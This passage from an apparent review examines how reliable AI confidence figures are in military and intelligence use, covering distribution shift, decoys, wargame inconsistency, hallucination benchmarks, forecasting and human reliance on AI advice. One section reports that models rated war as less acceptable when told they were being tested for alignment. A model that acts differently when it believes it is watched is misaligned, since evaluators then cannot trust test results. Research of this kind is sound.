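A calibration result holds for the conditions in which testers measured it, and military and intelligence work often departs from those conditions. Units fight in places and weather that the training data did not cover. Opponents hide, use decoys and plant false messages. The true answer may arrive months later or never, and it is often secret. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, so a model can be replaced before its reliability record is long enough to use.

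Tests on radar images, infrared images and language models suggest that confidence figures often become less accurate under such conditions, though by very different amounts. Most of these tests used public data or simulations, and none measured a deployed military system.

### Unfamiliar conditions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), the best-known study of distribution shift and calibration, degraded test images in steps and found that the networks' calibration worsened as the images did. Temperature scaling helped on ordinary images but lost much of its benefit on badly degraded ones, because the temperature had been set using ordinary images. Ensembles stayed the best calibrated as the images degraded.

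Later work shows the same problem on simple tasks. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a network on postal digits and house numbers, then tested it on a different collection of handwritten digits. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.5% to 16.2%.

How much calibration worsens depends on the model. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detectors for self-driving cars. One had an ECE of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, while detectors in the widely used YOLO family stayed well calibrated in all weather tested. A unit choosing between detectors should therefore compare their calibration in bad weather as well as their accuracy.

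Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but the echoes depend heavily on the viewing angle. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a target reflect most strongly. Recognition software often performs worse when the angle, the sensor or the target's configuration changes.

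A system could warn its user when a radar image looks unfamiliar. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a warning predicts mistakes. The researchers, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy random noise added. They examined four of the networks closely. Their detector flagged any image whose internal representation lay far from those of the training images.

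| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar, across the four networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1–2% | High |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real radar, similar angles | 16–32% | Lower |
| Real radar, much higher angle | 82–96% | Lower |

An officer who ignored every flagged image would have discarded at least 48% of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks mostly labelled correctly, but kept most of the real images taken at similar angles, on which the networks made more mistakes. At the higher angle, the network that flagged the most images was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that a detector of this kind cannot replace a measure of accuracy. An officer can still reasonably treat a flag as a sign that nobody has tested the system on such images, but the absence of a flag is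 no reason to trust a label.

Infrared drone images raise a more basic question, which is what counts as a right answer. A detector has to draw a box around a person as well as report a probability. Testers usually count the box as right if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. People in these images can be as small as 4 pixels by 12. If the detector's box is 2 pixels too far to the side and 1 too far up, the ratio is

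(2 × 11) / (48 + 48 − 22) = 22 / 74 ≈ 0.30

so the detection counts as wrong even though the box sits on the person. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, show what happens when engineers train a detector for calibration with this definition. The training lowered the probabilities of good detections, and calibration error rose at all three levels of background clutter, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least. A measure of distance that does not punish small targets judged 84% of the supposedly wrong detections to be right, and training with that measure gave better calibration.

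The increases were small, but the definition matters. A two-pixel difference might matter to someone aiming at the centre of the box, though not to a rescue team looking for a person. An "80%" from one detector can therefore mean something different from an "80%" from another, even if both are well calibrated by their makers' tests. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) also describes substantial shifts within and between the public collections of infrared images, so results on one collection may not carry over to another.

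### Deception

Weather does not react to a classifier, but an opponent does. Suppose that a classifier is right about 95 of every 100 vehicles it labels "launcher" with 95% confidence. The enemy then puts out three inflatable launchers for each real one, and the classifier scores them exactly as it scores the real ones. For every 95 real launchers there are now 285 decoys as well as the original 5 mistakes, so the share of right labels is

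95 / (95 + 5 + 285) ≈ 25%

The display still shows 95%, and no individual score has changed. A detector of unfamiliar images will also miss the decoys if they are good enough. Testers could correct the figure to 25% after inspecting enough of the targets, but the enemy could make the new figure wrong by changing the number of decoys.

An opponent can also attack the classifier directly. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a neural network choose the wrong category with high confidence. Attackers who have a copy of the network, or a similar one, can search for changes that raise the wrong category's score, so a high score is no longer evidence that the classification is correct. Scores can be worthless on manipulated images and still help identify ordinary mistakes, but this difference will show up in test results only if testers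 include manipulated images and report them separately.

A language model's stated confidence may refer to what a text says or to whether the text is true. A model may rightly report 99% confidence that an intercepted message gives Monday as the day a brigade left, even if the sender was lying. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, summarises an earlier benchmark, FaithEval, which gave models 4,900 problems with flawed source passages. When a passage did not contain the answer, models often gave a wrong answer with undue confidence instead of reporting that they could not tell. They also had trouble when documents contradicted one another, especially when the contradiction was subtle. Intelligence work routinely involves both missing information and contradictory sources.

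However, FaithEval only partly tests resistance to deception. When a passage contained a false statement, the benchmark marked answers right if they followed the passage and wrong if they fell back on what the model already knew. An analyst with a forged document would instead want the model to report what the document claims and add that the claim conflicts with other evidence. A high score on FaithEval would not show that a model can do this.

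### Language models in simulated crises

Military staffs have experimented with language models as advisers in wargames. Nobody can mark the advice as right or wrong, but researchers can check whether a model gives the same advice twice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested this with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read about a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and recommended a course of action to the president in its own words. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

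The researchers compared answers using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus BERTScore, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They first tested it on texts altered in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the words or sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or higher as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

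All five models were inconsistent enough to indicate real differences in their advice. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The researchers also removed the randomness from the models' choice of words and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, this could produce even more inconsistency than the randomness had. A staff officer who turned off the randomness would get the same answer every time and might think it was firm, even though a colleague who phrased the question differently would have received different advice.

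*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the closest newer test. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between listed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and framings produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

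| Model | All five answers agree (escalation) | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

These results cannot show whether models have become more consistent since 2024, because one study used free text and the other multiple choice. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the options on every run, which may have caused a little of the disagreement.

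Disagreement between runs, like semantic entropy, is useful to a decision-maker. If five runs produce both "no escalation" and "threaten nuclear force", the model's answer is unstable, which a single run would not have shown. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts that produced a non-nuclear answer in other runs. Agreement is much weaker evidence about reliability. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Consistency on one subject also does not carry over to another, as the models gave consistent answers to 99% of questions about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons.

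A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. Chupilkin did not measure confidence, so it is unclear whether a similar sentence would change how sure a model claims to be. But testers who want to know how a model will behave in a headquarters should give it prompts like the ones it will get there.

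### The hallucination rates quoted in defence commentary

*HalluLens* tested 13 models released in 2024 or earlier and found that they hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries and invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. War on the Rocks cites these figures in a warning about "frontier models". Rates this high would make language models almost useless for intelligence work, but they do not describe the models that the Pentagon was adopting in 2026.

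| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 85% |

(The figures are rounded.)

The 85% figure comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop and was never among the most capable models. The 94% figure comes from another model of that size, Mistral 7B, on questions about made-up animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. On the same questions, the figure was 66% for GPT-4o and 11% for Llama 3.1 405B.

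The range of 27 to 85% is also a share of the answers the models gave, excluding questions they refused. As a share of all questions, wrong answers ranged from 8% to 75% across the 13 models, with Llama 3.1 405B at only 12%.

The models had to answer from memory, whereas an analyst would usually supply documents. *HalluLens* reports much lower rates from a separate leaderboard on summarising news articles, where GPT-4o added unsupported content to 1.5% of its summaries in December 2024. Fifty contradictory intercepts are harder to summarise than one news article, so the rate in intelligence work could well be higher. The commentary's broader point that reliability varies enormously from task to task is correct and a good reason not to apply any of these percentages to a task the benchmark did not cover.

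### Forecasts of world events

Forecasts are the part of intelligence work where calibration is easiest to check, provided that the question has a deadline. The usual measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives these scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, for 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) | 0.096 |
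| General public | 0.121 |
| Best language model, with the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best language model, without it | 0.136 |

Specialised systems have since caught up. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts were indistinguishable in quality from those of superforecasters.

Older models can be useful even when they forecast worse than the people they assist. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four openly available models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. The topics included armed conflict but also economics and weather, and the models could not search for information. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts (about 0.095 against 0.076). Combining the two sets of forecasts still improved on the existing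 forecasts' score by 3.4%, because the models made somewhat different mistakes.

The benefit fell by about half when the researchers showed the model the existing forecast first. An agency that wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's probability before telling it what the analysts think.

Brier scores can be compared fairly only when everyone answers the same questions, because the score depends on how predictable the questions are. The similar scores of the best of these models (0.095) and the superforecasters (0.096) therefore do not show that they forecast equally well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score alone does not show how much a model knows about individual questions. If 5% of the events in a test happen, a program that answers "5%" every time scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about half the superforecasters' score, without knowing anything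 about any particular event.

If a model is well calibrated on questions about elections and interest rates, that is encouraging for an intelligence agency, but it is weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated on a foreign leader's private intentions.

### What can recalibration on local data repair?

The obvious response to all these problems is to collect cases from the place where a unit will use the system and correct the figures against them. This works well for a general bias, which a fitted curve or a new temperature can remove.

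A change in how common the targets are can even be corrected without labelled pictures, provided that someone knows the new mix. Suppose that launchers made up half the vehicles in the calibration data, and that the classifier reports 80% for a vehicle, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the new area there is only one launcher for every ten other vehicles. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of launchers to others / old ratio) = 4 × (0.1 / 1) = 0.4

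which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%. For a drone with a threshold of 43%, this correction changes the decision. The calculation assumes that launchers and other vehicles still look the way they did in the calibration data.

Recalibration cannot restore information that the system has lost. Accurate recalibration would have made the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program display 25% confidence. The operator would have stopped relying on it but would have been no closer to finding the missiles. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same limit in fog, where a fitted curve improved a detector's calibration but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

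With little data, the correction can also make calibration worse. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared several methods on a well-known collection of 3,671 radar images of military targets, where isotonic regression helped little or made calibration worse. Some researchers try to do without local data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, trains networks to depend less on fine visual detail, which new conditions tend to change most. Such methods may reduce miscalibration, but a unit would still need local cases to check whether they had.

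Those cases are hard to get in defence. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers do not give it the rights. Secrecy is another obstacle. Caballero and Jenkins describe "classification by combination", in which unclassified pieces of information become classified when combined. A set of test questions compiled from unclassified reports could become classified this way, and the supplier's engineers might then be unable to see which questions their model got wrong.

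Waiting for outcomes also causes problems. The method of Tiwari and colleagues leaves forecasts unchanged until 150 questions have known outcomes. Suppose an intelligence team makes five forecasts a week and each takes six months to resolve. The team would need 30 weeks to make 150 forecasts and another 26 to learn the last outcome, or about 13 months in total. Under the Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release, the team would probably have changed models several times by then.

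The team could run its old questions on each new model, but the model's training data may include the outcomes, which would make it look far better than it is. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by using only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ends. Secrecy helps here, because an outcome known only inside the agency is unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data. The agency could therefore test each new model on an archive of old classified judgements with confirmed answers. It would have to run those tests on its own secure network and keep the answers out of any data it shares with suppliers.

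### DARPA's competency programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made the most direct attempt to build military machines that assess their own abilities. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) began in January 2019, when DARPA (2019) noted that autonomous systems could not give real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting affected their abilities. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one of demonstrations. The systems were to tell their operators what they had learned, under which conditions, and how likely they were to succeed at a task. The programme is now complete, according to DARPA's *CAML*.

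CAML treated a self-assessment as something that could itself be wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists four measures that the programme used to check one:

- Coverage: whether the system has identified everything that affects its competence.
- Correctness: whether it knows what effect each of these influences has.
- Fidelity: whether it predicts its level of competence accurately.
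- Reliability: whether it keeps to the level it has stated.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from the defence company BAE Systems. Its engineers generated 80,000 images of a simulated road in rain, snow, dusk and darkness, and trained a network on half of them to estimate the distance to obstacles. A second model learned which conditions affected the network and predicted its performance. Coverage was above 95%. Correctness was 90% when the model had to name the one strategy the network would use, and 100% when it could give a distribution over several. Fidelity was 99% when the model used every detail of the conditions, but 80% when it summarised them in a few combinations, the version a busy operator would be more likely to read. Planer and Sierchio give no figure for reliability and don't explain how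 they turned a Brier score into a percentage for fidelity.

DARPA also paid for a study of what happens when conditions change during a task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places without hitting too many craters. Before setting off, the robot simulated each route and chose the one with the highest estimated chance of success. In one version it kept that estimate throughout. In another it compared its sensor readings with its predictions and recalculated the estimate whenever an observation was surprising, meaning that outcomes at least as improbable had a combined probability below 5%.

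Across 100 attempts in each condition, the two versions did equally well when the craters did not move. When the craters moved partway through, the version that recalculated made significantly more deliveries. This is good evidence that a confidence figure from the start of a mission can go out of date, and that a system can detect this without constantly recalculating. But the robot's internal model was an exact copy of the simulated world, apart from the obstacles it had not yet seen. A real robot's model would be wrong in other ways. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* warns more generally that a machine judging itself by its own model of the task can be confidently wrong about both itself and the task.

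### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

A different approach is to judge AI systems by the standards that apply to human analysts. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) turned the nine analytic standards of ICD 203 into a checklist called MAST. An evaluator gives the system 0 to 3 points on each standard, including how well it describes its sources, expresses uncertainty and considers alternatives. The three examples in the paper are illustrative and do not come from new tests.

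In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested MAST with professionals. They built two tools and made two versions of each, one designed to score well on MAST and the other to score badly. One tool compared a traveller's face with an identity photo, and the version designed to score well showed the AI's confidence and offered details about its performance. The other tool summarised documents for analysts searching for the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city.

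| | Face matching, high-MAST | Face matching, low-MAST | Document analysis, high-MAST | Document analysis, low-MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 airport security officers | 73 airport security officers | 11 intelligence analysts | 12 intelligence analysts |
| MAST rating (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Performance | 77% right | 75% right | Report score 2.8 | Report score 3.3 |

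(The trials scored each standard from 1 to 4.)

Users gave the better versions clearly higher MAST ratings, and some measures of trust rose as well. Performance did not differ significantly between versions of either tool, and the officers took about two seconds longer per pair of faces with the better version. The trial with analysts was too small to detect anything but a large effect. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which develops MAST into a method for designing such tools, also acknowledges that higher perceived trustworthiness does not guarantee better results.

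MAST has the same weakness as JSP 936 on calibration. It checks whether a system expresses uncertainty, but users' ratings cannot establish whether the figures are right. The trials measured eight outcomes, none of which was whether the displayed confidence matched the tool's accuracy. MAST could still be useful to designers as a list of things to include, as long as testers measure calibration separately.

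The trials are also weak evidence about whether today's language models can meet ICD 203. The document tool used BERT, an early language model, and the researchers improved its output by hand before the analysts saw it.

### Systems already in service

There is very little public evidence on the calibration of AI systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The public test figures for Maven measure only accuracy, and the Air Force program that overstated its confidence was only an experiment. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from its vendors, and that its operational testing office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

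Even research on military sensing often leaves out calibration. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) tests a general-purpose model for radar images on twelve classification, detection and segmentation benchmarks, but acknowledges that it addresses calibration only indirectly.

Secret test results may well exist, and there are good reasons not to publish them. For example, an enemy who knew that a classifier was overconfident over snow would know where to put decoys. But this doesn't justify withholding the results from the officer using the classifier.

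## Do people decide better when they see the reports?

People decide better with accurate confidence figures than with inaccurate ones. It is less clear that they decide better with an accurate figure than with none, and researchers have hardly tested this on soldiers or intelligence analysts. The drone in the earlier calculations always took the action with the lower expected loss, but a person may ignore the figure, rely on it too much, or have no better information when it is low.

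### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made the first error, and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings made that error more likely to become fatal.

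According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Their system queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The summary doesn't mention any figure on the screen for how often such symbols were wrong. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their battery was operating without its usual communications equipment.

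The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the heavy reliance on automatic operation and called for more operator control.

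To save the Tornado, a confidence figure would have had to reflect how rare real missiles were. Suppose that one friendly flight in 10,000 set off the symbol, and that the enemy fired one real missile for every 50,000 friendly flights. Five out of six symbols would then be friendly aircraft, and a well-calibrated display would have shown a 17% chance of a real missile. But a crew with a minute to act, who believed their own lives were at risk, might have fired even at 17%.

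People can trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

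### Friend or foe?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way. The researchers call these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but participants never saw a probability for an individual aircraft.

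Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Participants couldn't use this description to judge the recommendations, because the researchers decided at random whether each one was right. The experiment therefore measures how much a claim about reliability sways people, but not whether a true claim would help them.

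A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people rely on it more. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, those in the middle after 25%, and those with the most after 16%.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The last two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

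| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer for a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer for an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong advice from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, cadets who received wrong advice followed it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Military training may be the reason, but participants were not randomly assigned to receive it. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and chatbots became common in between.

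The cadets rejected correct advice from the AI 229 times and followed wrong advice, an error known as automation bias, 20 times. Some of the rejections may only show that the cadets were sure of their first answer, but a commander who worried only about over-reliance would overlook most of the mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' preference for well-tested advisers as a sign of good judgement. In service it probably would be, because a test record is usually evidence of reliability, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

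### Does a better figure lead to better decisions?

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that the accuracy of reported confidence matters. In the study, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage beside it, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but each group saw different confidence percentages.

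| AI's average stated confidence | Participants' adoption of its advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people's accuracy fell by about five points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

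In a second experiment, another 126 people got feedback on every practice answer and were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, rejected more of its good advice, and ended up no more accurate. Correcting confidence figures that are too high is therefore better than warning people about them.

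People who read a language model's answer often see no figure for how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers without one. Its 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates scored only about 0.6, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

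The researchers also had the models include the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers. In an analysis of only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers judged the answers' reliability better, but they were no more accurate than before when they had to answer the questions themselves. Most readers had no expertise in the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

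Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the decision-maker has a better option than accepting it. An officer who can order another drone pass has one, but a minister reading a summary of intercepts may not, unless the analyst who wrote it is available.

All of Li and colleagues' participants saw a figure, so the results don't show that a figure is better than no figure. The closest test with professionals is Salehi and colleagues' trial, in which airport security officers did not do significantly better with the version of the tool that displayed the AI's confidence. The two versions also differed in other ways.

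### How a calibrated figure can mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated figure can be a poor guide for someone who also has their own view. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this with a small example in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. This version uses the surveillance drone, with an officer now choosing whether to follow each vehicle or keep scanning.

The officer first forms a low, medium or high suspicion that a vehicle is an adversary rather than a civilian, and then sees the AI's probability. There are 600 vehicles, 100 for each combination of suspicion and probability that occurs. The table gives the share of vehicles in each combination that are adversaries.

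| Officer's suspicion | AI reports 40% | AI reports 50% | AI reports 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | none | none |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | none |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, its 50% column contains 200 vehicles, of which 80 + 20 = 100 are adversaries. The officer's suspicion is also informative, since the share of adversaries rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as suspicion grows. But in the 50% column, the vehicles that the officer suspects more are less likely to be adversaries. This could happen if officers are most suspicious of vehicles under netting, and the netted vehicles that the AI scores at 50% are mostly farm trailers.

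A sensible officer who follows a vehicle at one level of suspicion will also follow it at a higher level if the AI's figure is the same. Any officer who obeys that rule must make a mistake somewhere in the middle column. With the drone's costs (75 for following a civilian and 100 for missing an adversary), the totals for the 600 vehicles are:

| Rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Use only the AI's figure | 21,000 |
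| Use only the officer's suspicion | 18,500 |
| Best rule in which more suspicion or a higher figure never counts against following | 14,500 |
| Best possible rule | 10,500 |

The officer gains by combining the two sources but can get the last 4,000 only by treating high suspicion as a reason to hold back, which few people would think to do.

The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the reader's own confidence. For vehicles in the middle column, the AI would then report 20% when the officer is highly suspicious and 80% when the officer is moderately suspicious. The property that matters is what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call "human alignment", which means that a case never becomes less likely to be positive when the person's confidence and the AI's both stay the same or rise. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect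 alignment also makes the best policy more efficient to learn.

The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, but not that they are common. In existing data from 471 people on four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with AI help did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities, which also had the fewest conflicts between the two sources. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways.

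*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) later tested the idea directly in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards some players saw so that alignment varied. After a bad first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group.

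However, these groups saw different selections of cards, which could explain some of the gap. A fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's figures recalibrated to suit the players' own confidence. Comparing these two groups is a fairer test of recalibration, and it showed a gain of about 2 points. The recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer version to produce a larger gain.

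### Should a display adjust the figure to suit its reader?

Some researchers would go further and show a figure that is deliberately wrong. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, noticed that people changed their response after only about half of the advice they received. They built a model of this behaviour from thousands of earlier responses and used it to choose two numbers, α and β, in the formula

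displayed probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × L + β)))

where L is the natural logarithm of the odds that the AI's answer is right. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, a true 60% appears as 80%, and no answer ever appears with less than 73%. In tests on four tasks, the exaggerated figures improved people's final answers. (The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants.)

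The argument for inflating the displayed figure is that a display is meant to help people make good decisions. If readers predictably treat 60% as though it were 50%, showing them a higher figure may lead them to the action that a true 60% justifies.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that an overconfident AI made decisions worse, because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the exaggeration to their participants' behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues simply shifted the AI's average confidence. But the right adjustment evidently depends on the reader, and it may even be to understate confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. Part-way through, they saw the predictions of a classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw only labels, another saw well-calibrated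 probabilities, and the last saw probabilities that understated the classifier's accuracy. When they later worked without the AI, only the last group was better calibrated than before. All three groups became about 3 or 4 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

This experiment measured what people learned but did not measure how well they decided with the AI's help. A cautious display might therefore suit a training course but not an operations room.

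In defence, the case against showing false figures is strong. Several people often use the same figure in turn, and an analyst who sees 80% instead of the true 60% may copy it into a report, where "likely" becomes "very likely". Software may later compare the false figure with a threshold. Testers could no longer check the display by counting how often answers marked 80% are right. The adjustment would also need refitting as readers gained experience, and Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that readers who found out about it would trust the whole system less. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

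Calibrating for each level of the reader's confidence avoids most of these objections, because the figure is still a true frequency. But two officers could then see 20% and 80% for the same vehicle, and both figures would be correct, because each applies to cases where the reader is as confident as that officer. They would need to know this before comparing figures. The system would also need to record each officer's view before showing the figure, and testers would need enough labelled cases for every level of confidence.

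A unit whose officers under-react to the figures has a simpler option, which is to display the true probability next to the decision threshold.

### Numbers, words, sets and refusals

No experiment has compared all the ways of presenting an AI's confidence on one task, so any ranking involves some guesswork.

Numbers are the only format that a reader can compare with a threshold, but Li and colleagues' participants took them at face value even when they were wrong. The "not sure" experiment showed that words affect readers too, and three levels of wording may be enough to rank answers for checking. But readers differ on what the words mean, as they did in the dispute over intelligence reports. Grammar can matter as well. Dreslin and Baweja cite a finding that people react differently to "I am certain" and "It is uncertain" depending on how expert the speaker is, which complicates the choice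 of wording for a language model whose expertise varies by subject. A band such as "70–80%" keeps some of the advantages of a number without implying more precision than the tests support.

A prediction set such as "launcher or lorry" is probably most useful when the officer can tell the listed options apart. It adds little in a friend-or-foe task, which has only two categories.

Refusing to answer protects people from figures they might misread, but it also withholds many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a language model that is wrong 25% of the time and has to reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding answers. Given how well current models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, it would need to discard more than half of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep fewer than 375 of the 750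 right ones, along with about 20 wrong ones. An analyst with time to check would do better to receive the doubtful answers too, clearly marked.

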